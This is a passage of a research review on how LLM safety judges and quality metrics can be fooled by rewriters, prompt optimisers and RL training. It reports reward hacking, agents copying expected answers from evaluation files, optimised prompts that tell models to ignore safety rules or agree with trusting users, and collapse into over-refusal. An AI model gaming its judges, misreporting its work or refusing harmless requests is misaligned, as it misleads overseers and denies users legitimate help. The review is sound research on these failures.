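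In a simplified example, the list of numbers is a count of each word, and the original is "Bleach removes mould from bathroom tiles within ten minutes. It is not safe to mix with ammonia." A safety judge might flag the second sentence because it mentions a dangerous mixture, and a rewriter might then change it to satisfy the judge. The table compares three possible rewrites.

| Rewrite | Word-count cosine | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? |
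|---|---|---|---|
| The same text without "not" | 0.97 | No | No |
| The first sentence only | 0.73 | Yes | No |
| "Ten minutes of bleach will clear mouldy bathroom tiles, but adding ammonia is dangerous." | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |

The most dangerous rewrite has the highest similarity, and the only faithful one has the lowest. This is because when a rewriter only deletes words, and no word occurs twice, the cosine is the square root of the share of words that remain, regardless of which words they are. With a threshold of 0.70, a rewriter could delete half of the text, including every warning, and still pass.

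Learned embeddings are better than word counts because they treat "mould" and "mouldy" as related, so they would rate the faithful paraphrase much higher. But they still compress a whole text into one list of numbers, which a single "not" may barely change. Checking entailment in both directions catches both bad rewrites in the table, while the one-way check accepts the rewrite that omits the warning.

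Studies of text simplification, a related task, confirm that similarity is a rough guide. For simplified German texts, *DETECT* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.48 between BERTScore and human ratings of preserved meaning. A model trained for the purpose reached 0.68, but it still gave high scores to many texts that people rated low. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that the usual measures regularly score simplified legal sentences higher than human judges do. For a safety rewriter, scoring too high is worse than scoring too low, because it lets bad rewrites through instead of wasting good ones.

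### The joint score

Detoxification contests need a single number to rank the entries. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, used the average over all texts of

J = non-toxicity × similarity × fluency,

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Non-toxicity is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is neutral, and similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. For fluency they used ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences the rewrite shares with one written by a person.

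Multiplication prevents a system from winning on one factor alone. An exact copy of the toxic text has a perfect similarity of 1, but copying averaged a joint score of only 0.126 across nine languages because the copies were still toxic. However, a gain in one factor can offset a loss in another. Raising non-toxicity from 0.80 to 0.99, for instance, makes up for a fall in similarity from 0.85 to 0.69. And if the three rewrites about bleach were equally fluent and non-toxic, the one that recommends a dangerous mixture would win.

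The individual factors have faults too. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared such measures with human ratings of the output of 20 systems in nine languages. ChrF had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in five of the languages, including English. It penalises any good rewrite that uses different words from the human-written one. They also note that a classifier's probability ignores how toxic the original was, and that comparing a rewrite only with the original penalises the rewording that detoxification often requires. Joint scores also aren't comparable between languages. In the study by Dementieva and colleagues, human rewrites averaged 0.790 in Ukrainian but 0.201 in Chinese.

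A later version of the score, used in a 2025 contest, bases 60% of the similarity score on comparison with a human rewrite and replaces ChrF with a learned measure of fluency. The human rewrite helps in a contest, but a rewriter in live use has none to compare with. *AMEND* (2026) instead sets a separate minimum for each quality, then ranks the rewrites that meet every minimum. A very low toxicity score then can't make up for lost meaning, although each minimum still depends on an imperfect measure.

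### What human raters found

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) tested how much freedom a rewriter should have. A language model rewrote each of 60 offensive English texts twice, once when required to change only the harmful phrases it was given and once when free to rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared each pair of rewrites without knowing which was which.

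The free rewrite won on 39 texts and the narrow one on 15, with no clear winner on six. People who preferred the free version mostly said that it removed more harm or that the narrow one left too much. People who preferred the narrow version mostly said that the free one changed too much or lost meaning. On the 30 texts Park classed as strongly offensive, the methods were about even, with 14 wins for the narrow rewrite and 13 for the free one. On the 30 milder texts, the free rewrite won 26 to 1, possibly because the insult in a milder text often lies in the whole sentence rather than a single word. However, Park assigned the two classes without independent checks and cautions against using them to choose a method.

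Park also calculated a weighted score for half of the texts,

Q = λ · (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) · similarity,

which has the same two ingredients as a typical rewriter's objective. With all the weight on similarity, the narrow rewrite won 86.7% of the comparisons. With all the weight on toxicity, it won 23.3%. Going by the average scores, the two methods would tie at a λ of about 0.32. The choice of weight therefore largely decides which kind of rewriting looks better, and the formula offers no guidance on how to choose it. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, shared people's overall preference for free rewriting but showed almost no difference between strong and mild texts.

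The 2025 contest was a small test of selecting rewrites by the joint score itself. The system described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) wrote three candidates for each text and kept the one with the highest joint score. It ranked first on average, both in the nine languages for which the organisers supplied human-written training examples and in six others. After the contest, the organisers replaced the non-toxicity and similarity measures with a language model they had trained on human comparisons, and the system fell to third in both groups.

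That is only weak evidence of fitting to the score. In the first group, the system's lead over the organisers' best baseline grew from 0.010 to 0.030 under the new judge. If much of its original score had come from quirks in the old measures, the lead should have shrunk. Selecting among three candidates is also very mild optimisation.

Dang and D'Elia manually reviewed 150 rewrites in each language and found that about 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. In Hebrew, where many of the texts were political, the system sometimes removed legitimate criticism and sometimes left hostility in place. In French and Italian, it replaced strong insults with milder ones such as "idiot". The system also missed "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for something worthless. Dialect can therefore lead a system to change harmless speech in one dialect and overlook insults in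 another.

*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) reports the most favourable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and in three dialects. Three native speakers then rated all eight rewrites of each of 300 posts. They found that the rewrites removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases and kept the meaning in 86% to 93%, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. One rewrite removed the insult from "No, you are the dog, you pig" but kept the accusation, saying that the other person was the one behaving unacceptably.

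So a capable model with clear instructions can usually remove offensive language without losing the point. However, El-Haj did not optimise the rewrites against a classifier, so the study can't show how such optimisation would affect them. Before the raters saw the outputs, a reviewer also oversaw the replacement of refusals, summaries and rewrites that substantially changed the meaning. Between 12% and 25% of the rewrites added new content, most often in GPT-5's dialect versions.

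All 84,000 rewrites in the same study exceeded an embedding similarity threshold of 0.70, including those that the raters said had lost the original meaning. In Modern Standard Arabic, both models had an average similarity of about 0.92, but the raters found that Gemini kept the meaning in 92.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 86.3%. GPT-5 did worse even though it changed less of the wording, so keeping more of the original text didn't guarantee that the meaning was preserved.

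### When the meaning is the harm

All these measures reward a rewrite for keeping the original meaning, but sometimes the meaning itself is harmful. "The bloody bus is late again" loses nothing important without the swear word. "I know where you live, and you'll regret this" contains no swear words, and a politer version would still be a threat.

Annotators run into this often. When Dementieva and colleagues collected toxic comments for people to rewrite, only 1,103 of 3,521 German comments and 1,007 of 2,328 Hindi ones were suitable. For Chinese, the annotators could mark a text as toxic and impossible to rewrite. The resulting datasets mostly contain texts whose harm is in the wording, so good results on them are weak evidence of how a rewriter would handle an answer that contains dangerous instructions.

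When an answer is entirely harmful, high similarity between the rewrite and the original is a bad sign. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour and the model explains how, the right correction is a refusal, which any check for preserved meaning would reject. Campbell and colleagues' training pairs replace the whole response, so they suit this case but not an answer that is only partly harmful, like the one about the barking dog, where the correction should drop the sleeping tablet and keep the rest.

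An evaluation can handle all of these cases if people first decide which parts of a text should go and which should stay, then check each part separately. This takes more work than calculating a cosine, and people will sometimes disagree. A warning about mixing bleach with ammonia should stay, even though it describes a dangerous mixture, because it helps readers avoid making it.

A company can reasonably rewrite its own model's answer, but a chat message belongs to the person who wrote it. Dementieva and colleagues recommend suggesting a detoxified version to users instead of forcing it on them. El-Haj warns that automatic rewriting can weaken legitimate political speech and remove evidence of abuse. If a platform quietly turns a threat into a polite complaint, the person who receives it won't know they are in danger.

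## Revising instructions and drafts repeatedly against a judge

A system can fit its judge's errors without changing any model's weights. It only needs a loop in which a model reads the judge's scores and writes something new in response. The model may revise a single draft or the standing instructions that shape every reply. Wachi and colleagues did not test such loops, but other researchers have studied them, mostly on tasks other than safety.

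### One model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge graded an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author read the grades and suggestions and rewrote the essay. Each essay went through five rounds of grading and rewriting.

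For comparison, 23 people with a background in the humanities graded the essays using the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each version in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. They call this the offline judge because its grades didn't influence the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than people did, and its scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few rounds. With GPT-4, the judge's scores diverged less from the human scores, which were rising for the later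 essays.

The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so something in the conversation changed GPT-3.5's grades, and it was not simply overrating its own prose. Pan and colleagues then varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history therefore seemed to matter more than the length of that history.

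Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model and agreed with people. With only 23 essays per setting, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. They also never paired two different models, so their experiment can't show whether a different judge would have done better.

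### How GEPA revises a prompt

A prompt optimiser searches for standing instructions that score well across many tasks. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser of that name (short for Genetic-Pareto) that uses two language models. The executor does the tasks by following a prompt, and the optimiser model reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The process has six steps:

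1. GEPA starts a pool of candidate prompts with one simple prompt. It runs this prompt on every task in a validation set and records the scores.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs the executor with it on a small trial batch of other tasks, typically between three and ten.
3. The optimiser model reads the prompt, the executor's work, the scores and any written feedback. It reflects on what went well or badly and writes a new version of the prompt.
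4. The executor repeats the trial batch with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the new prompt.
5. If the score does improve, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on every validation task.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Always picking the best overall prompt in step 2 could keep the search stuck on one early idea. GEPA instead uses Pareto selection, which keeps any prompt that is the best at something. The invented scores below show how it works.

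| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

GEPA drops C because B does at least as well on every task and better on some. A has the lowest average, but it has the top score on two tasks and B has the top score on three, counting ties, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5.

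This process offers little protection against a judge that overrates some feature of the text, because the same judge scores the trial batch, the validation set and the final choice. A prompt that exploits the judge's error can pass all three. Pareto selection may even help keep such a prompt in the pool. If A's score of 0.9 were wrong, A would still have a good chance of becoming the basis for the next revision.

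GEPA is also efficient. Agrawal and colleagues found that it beat a standard reinforcement learning method by an average of 6% across six tasks, including maths and multi-step question answering, while using up to 35 times fewer runs.

### What GEPA does with a flawed reward

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied GEPA to three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. GEPA received only these proxy rewards, while the researchers also calculated a true reward. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the optimiser was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus, depending on the run.

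The first task used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option or fake grading code. The proxy rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise, while the true reward always went to the correct answer.

In another task, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and summaries of their past conversations showed whether they trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The proxy rewarded agreement with trusting users and sensible replies to sceptical ones. The true reward applied the criteria for sceptical users to everyone.

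The last task was to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge read the whole response, so honest self-criticism could lower the score. The true reward averaged two scores, one for the chain with all commentary removed and one for genuine self-criticism.

The table shows results for the prompts with the highest proxy reward, and the ranges cover six types of hint. The last column gives the share of responses that used the exploit, out of those where it was possible.

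| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Responses using the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Across the runs, optimisation generally raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward, but it didn't make the executor worse at everything. The figures for the multiple-choice task imply that the executor still correctly answered roughly four in five of the questions that had no hints.

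The word-chain task most resembles a safety pipeline, because its judge could be misled. On the other two tasks, the proxy rewarded the wrong behaviour by design, so even a perfect judge would have encouraged it. The best word-chain prompt included an instruction to call every link valid and never express doubt. Only about 8% of the responses still contained proper self-criticism, so the true reward of 0.24 implies that the chains alone scored about 0.40. The judge gave an average of 0.63 when the confident commentary was included.

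### Exploits in plain words

Prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually described the exploit openly. The best prompt for the black-square hint contained an instruction to choose the marked option, followed by "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." The best prompt for delusional ideas divided users into believers and sceptics and set out a strategy for each. Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning, and those models mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning.

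Because the exploit was in the prompt, Biddulph and Carroll could delete it. They told Gemini 3 Pro what the exploit was and had it remove the parts of the prompt that encouraged it. The edited prompts led to less exploitation, lower proxy reward and higher true reward than the unedited ones. In one prompt about delusional ideas, the edit removed the instructions to sort users by trust and agree with the trusting ones. The remaining advice, to reject the idea kindly and recommend professional support, now applied to every user.

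An exploit can be hard to spot in a long prompt among instructions that have no effect. Biddulph and Carroll therefore also had a model search for parts of the prompt it could remove without losing much reward. This could shorten prompts by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened prompts described the exploit as often as the originals.

A few prompts encouraged an exploit without describing it, most often because an edit had left traces. Calling the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the fake grading code more often. A list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such oddities.

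These results depend heavily on knowing what to look for. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks with known exploits that need no step-by-step reasoning. In three of their four versions of GEPA, they also told the optimiser model to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to propose them. All the prompts in the table and the results on deleting exploits come from such runs.

When the optimiser model wasn't told to look for exploits, GEPA still found the multiple-choice exploits and described them almost as reliably. On each of the other two tasks, exploitation rose above 60% in only one run. In the word-chain run, the prompts described the exploit for 32% of the responses that used it, compared with 93% at similar exploitation rates when the model had been told to look. An optimiser with ordinary instructions may find fewer exploits but describe them less clearly, although a single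 run is weak evidence.

A prompt also doesn't need to mention something the executor already does. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the executor rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt, and the optimised prompts didn't mention self-criticism. Similarly, a model that already adds apologies and disclaimers could score well with a judge that overrates them, and there would be no sign of this in its prompt.

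### A gain that another judge confirmed

Optimising against LLM judges can also bring real improvements. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on a system that researches questions and writes reports with citations. Wrong answers earned no reward. The reward for correct answers depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims. LLM judges scored relevance and support, while a simple lookup checked whether each page existed.

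GEPA used 24 tasks for trial batches and another 24 for validation. On the validation tasks, the winning prompt raised the average reward by 0.202. On 500 tasks about topics GEPA had not seen, the gain was only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, but it was statistically clear. Two repeat runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the unseen topics.

Memorised training answers probably don't explain why the gain shrank. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but even on those questions it improved the reward by only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the memorised answers were useless and that the validation gain was inflated mainly because GEPA chose the best of several prompts using few tasks and noisy scores. This is the winner's curse that Khalaf and colleagues describe.

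The test on unseen topics can't rule out fitting to the judges, because the same judges scored it. Lumer and colleagues therefore rescored 12 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign in them that the improvement came from the original judges' quirks. GEPA was also limited to 240 runs. The lookup and the requirement for a correct answer were probably harder to exploit than a judge's general impression.

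The form of the feedback also mattered. In a separate comparison, prompts gained 0.075 on unseen topics when the optimiser model received its usual comments on each part of the reward. When it received only a single number, the prompts gained 0.040 in validation but lost 0.021 on unseen topics. Each figure is the average of only two runs. Still, many guard classifiers return only a probability, which would give an optimiser very little information about what to fix.

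### Failures in working systems

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists eleven kinds of failure from several months of running prompt optimisers on legal documents and code. One is copied vocabulary, which Wahi also cites in the theoretical comparison of training, selection and prompt revision. An agent looked for defects in contract clauses, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser revised the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

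Wahi calls the gain entirely lexical, but some of it may have corrected the judge's mistakes. The same judge had failed at least one sound explanation for lacking an expected phrase, and adding the phrase would turn such a failure into a deserved pass. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The test sets that used this judge had at most 19 cases each, and in a set that small, 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%, so unless Wahi pooled several sets, the two rates must come from different numbers of cases.

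Another failure occurred while an optimiser was tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser revised the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text with no ratings, and the program that read its output silently entered a 3 for each missing rating. The reference scores were, on average, closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the placeholder as the best version, and only a human check caught the mistake. A safety pipeline that treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" would have the same weakness.

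Errors in the reference answers also made the agent's prompt worse. A bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one without the tax clauses it needed. The agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the rules about tax clauses from the prompt. A guard classifier with systematic false alarms could similarly mislead an optimiser by making useful instructions look harmful.

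Some agents found files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers instead of doing the task. One agent got a perfect score on 47 contract cases this way, but scored 68.1% without access to the files. A faulty case exposed the cheating, because no honest analysis could have produced its expected answer.

Wahi later added safeguards, including a language model that reviewed each proposed revision. This model approved six revisions that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

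All these failures come from one author's systems, and none involves a safety judge. Nine of the ten test sets cover legal and commercial documents, and the other covers code. All the models belong to one family, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work, so the list can't show how common each one is.

### Tuning safety settings automatically

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) applied automatic search directly to safety. The system combined Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model, with four optional safety instructions and a guard classifier. The classifier was either off or set to replace a reply with a standard refusal when the probability of harm reached a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. These options gave 48 possible configurations.

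Abdulkadir tested all of them on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. A search program called Optuna then looked for the configuration with the lowest value of

0.4 · malware success + 0.4 · jailbreak success + 0.1 · flagged harmless replies + 0.1 · delay.

Optuna found configurations about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. However, the same classifier filtered the replies and decided which ones were harmful, with no independent judge to test the configurations. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filtering and the judging would share the classifier's blind spots.

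With no safety instructions and the filter set to 0.5, the system should have replaced every reply that the classifier considered harmful. Yet the classifier still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful, down from 98% without the filter. The most likely explanation is that the classifier, which also reads the prompt, marked the replacement refusals as harmful. If so, the reported success rates are a poor measure of how much harm reached users.

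The scores for harmless requests are equally hard to interpret. When there were no safety instructions, turning on the same filter reduced the share of harmless requests with flagged replies from 42% to 22%. It did this by replacing answers with refusals, so much of the apparent improvement was probably over-refusal. The objective didn't measure whether the answers were useful.

### Tampering with the feedback

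An attacker could also corrupt the scores that an optimiser receives. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, used batches of harmful requests to optimise GPT-4.1's standing instructions over 50 rounds. The attack success rate on other harmful requests started at 7% to 8%, and they measured how far it had risen at its highest point.

When the feedback was a genuine helpfulness score, harmful requests alone did not raise the attack success rate, which fell by 2 percentage points. When Zhao and colleagues secretly replaced that score with one for harmfulness, the rate rose by 48 points. The optimiser model was still told to improve helpfulness, but it wrote prompts that instructed GPT-4.1 to ignore its safety rules.

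An attacker can mislead the optimiser model without access to the scoring system. Zhao and colleagues added fake scores to the text of the requests, with high scores for those most likely to produce harmful answers. The optimiser treated the fake scores as real feedback, and the attack's success rate rose by 23 points. Clearly marking where each request began and ended cut the increase to 7 points.

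Feedback that ignores safety can be dangerous even if no one has tampered with it. When Zhao and colleagues used a genuine score for correctness instead of helpfulness, the attack success rate rose by 18 points.

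## Training model weights against a safety judge

A developer can't delete an exploit from a model's weights as easily as from a prompt. Recent experiments mostly use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and the judge scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

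where r is its own score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It usually also limits the size of each update and adds a KL penalty.

If all eight scores are the same, the group provides no training signal. If they differ, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small difference the same weight as a large one. When seven responses score 0.99 and one scores 0.94, the low one has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. This arithmetic can also reinforce a judge's errors. If a model writes eight harmful responses and the judge gives seven of them 0 but mistakenly gives the eighth 1, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, and training makes similar responses more likely.

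### A rewriter trained on two judges

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a rewriter on scores from a safety judge and a quality judge. The rewriter prepares training text for another model, so no user reads its output. They split web documents into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. The rewriter had to copy the continuation exactly if it was safe and make it safe if it wasn't. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which would refuse to rewrite unsafe text without this training.

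For a safe continuation, the reward was 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. For an unsafe continuation x and its rewrite x′, it was

R = ½ · [J_quality(x′, x) + J_safety(x′)].

J_safety averages five verdicts on whether the rewrite is safe. J_quality averages five comparisons in which the judge decides whether the rewrite or the original follows more coherently from the beginning of the document.

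No rewriter can game the exact-copy test, but the test applies only to safe text. For unsafe text, neither judge checks whether the rewrite keeps the harmless part of the original, so a coherent continuation on a different subject could get the maximum score.

By the end of training, the rewriter reproduced 98% of the tokens in safe continuations. Its rewrites of unsafe ones shared about 63% of their tokens with the original, close to the figure at the start, so training did not make it discard more of the text. But token overlap doesn't show whether the harm was in the part that changed.

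The judge was another fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and it also produced the rewriter's published validation scores. The only independent evidence comes from models later trained on the rewrites. Tan and colleagues trained one small model from scratch on original documents and another on rewritten ones. The two wrote about equally well, but on a set of safety tests graded by a different model, the one trained on rewrites scored 96.7 and the other 85.2, so the rewrites did make text safer by another judge's standard.

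In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own outputs, with no judge to select among them. It ended up producing strings of words or symbols that they call "meaningless - but safe". A judge's error didn't cause this, but safety scores alone wouldn't have revealed it.

Other researchers have trained the model that answers the user, so their results apply less directly to rewriters. An answering model can always refuse, and the closest a rewriter can come to that is replacing the text with a refusal or something bland.

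### Collapse into refusal

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using only the verdict of its own guard classifier as the reward. The reward was 1 when the guard marked both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts were harmful, so the model never lost reward by refusing. A second version of the reward used a helpfulness score, w, from another model and capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Two judges not used in the reward then measured safety. The table gives the results for responses generated without step-by-step reasoning.

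| Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The model refused 96.6% of them, so even if it refused every harmful prompt, it also refused at least 64% of the harmless ones. Only the refusal rate revealed this problem. The outside judges correctly gave the model almost perfect marks, because refusals are safe, and its scores on maths and coding tests hardly changed.

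*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also gives a high reward only to responses that are both safe and helpful. A model that can't safely do what the user asked can still earn a good reward by offering a safe alternative. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding outcomes alone was not enough. With competing rewards, its model learned to reason through a risky request instead of shutting down its reasoning, and still gave a safe answer. Some new models still over-refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

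Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward for models that are given an image and a question and either answer or refuse. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Another also compared keywords with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which outputs were reward hacking. The reward hacking rate for a 2-billion-parameter model was 42.6% with the first reward and 25.5% with the second. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 18.3% and 11.9%. Ambiguous requests raised the smaller model's rate under the first reward to 48.1%.

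Yao and colleagues also rewarded the model for citing evidence from the image, which they checked by keyword matching. This raised the hacking rate at every model size, because a response can mention an object without using it. These rewards were fixed rules, and the first reward favoured refusal by design. The results therefore show how quickly a model adopts a one-sided rule, but little about how it finds errors in a learned judge.

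Training against a judge can also reduce harmful answers and refusals together. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct together, in a set-up close to an output rewriter. One copy answers the user. The other reads and labels the draft, and sends back comments for a revision if it finds the draft unsafe or needlessly cautious. The answering copy earned a reward only when an LLM judge found its response neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal. The commenting copy's reward depended on whether its comments improved the response and whether it had labelled the draft correctly.

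| System | Average attack success | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Answering model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Trained pair | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training also made the commenting copy more selective. It commented on 6.7% of drafts for ordinary requests, down from 42.6%. Part of this success probably comes from the training prompts, which included many harmless requests that look harmful, so the judge could penalise the model when it used refusal as a shortcut.

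### Keeping replies away from the threshold

Ball and Haupt argue that training a model to avoid its filter often leaves replies close to the filter's threshold, where the filter is most likely to release a harmful reply or block a harmless one. In their value formula, a released reply is worth u − t and a blocked reply is worth −c(1 − t), where u is usefulness, t is the probability of harm and c is the penalty for blocking a harmless reply. Replies near the threshold are therefore worth least.

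Whether training pushes replies to just below the filter's threshold depends on the reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the model earns 1 − t, where t is the reply's score, lowering the score from 0.49 to 0.10 still increases the reward, so training keeps pushing the reply away from the threshold. If the model earns 1 for any reply the filter releases, both scores earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the score lower. Ball and Haupt did not train a model with either reward, so their experiments don't measure how much ordinary training crowds replies near the threshold.

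Their own method, Boundary Guidance, uses GRPO with the reward

R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5, and u − t if t < 0.5.

A reward model supplies u and Llama Guard 2 supplies t. Ball and Haupt describe this as their value formula with c = 1, "up to constants", but the constant they drop applies only to blocked replies. The reward is therefore one point higher for a certainly harmful reply than for a certainly safe one with the same u. This may have done little damage, because the filter blocks certainly harmful replies and the reward model probably gives them a lower u.

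They also tried a version without u, which rewards certainty in either direction equally. GPT-4.1 graded the filtered system's replies to 1,000 prompts, scoring harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. Each cell in the table gives harm, then helpfulness.

| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Guard's score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 |
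| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models and changed helpfulness only slightly. When trained on the guard's score alone, the smallest model refused almost everything, while the three larger ones did about as well as before. Ball and Haupt suggest the small model lacked the capacity to do better. The larger models may also have avoided Qwen3-4B's collapse because 3,000 of the 7,880 training prompts were ordinary instructions, for which a normal answer already gets a good safety score.

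In a third version, whenever Llama Guard 2 rated a prompt unsafe, the reward favoured more obviously harmful replies because the filter was expected to catch them. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's 1,000 replies, up from 33. But average harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because some openly harmful replies got through. Moving replies away from the judge's threshold helps only if the judge is reliable when its confidence is high.

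### Checking a judge before and during training

Lee, Moon and colleagues studied what training does to a judge's confident misses in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026). Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that reads a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the answer to a fixed question is yes. If Jev gives either answer a probability of at least 0.93, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system can pass the response to a stronger LLM judge.

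Lee and colleagues propose four stages of checks for any judge of this kind:

1. Fix the wording of the question, then choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the judge is right at least 95% of the time on a small labelled set.
2. Run the judge on responses that people have labelled, to see which way its confident errors go and whether other judges share them.
3. Train a model on the judge's score while two other judges, which have no influence on the reward, track the harm that gets through.
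4. Have people label responses from the end of training.

When the judge's maker releases a new version, a developer repeats the second stage, checks that the old threshold still works, and repeats the third stage on models trained with the new version. A developer who switches to a different judge has to complete all four stages with it.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When Lee and colleagues let two guard classifiers skip the same share of difficult cases, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard 33. Each missed about half of the 30 that Jev missed. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them.

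Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but would have required the stronger judge to check 63% of all responses instead of 19%. A new version of Jev had 29 confident misses, so the update hardly helped.

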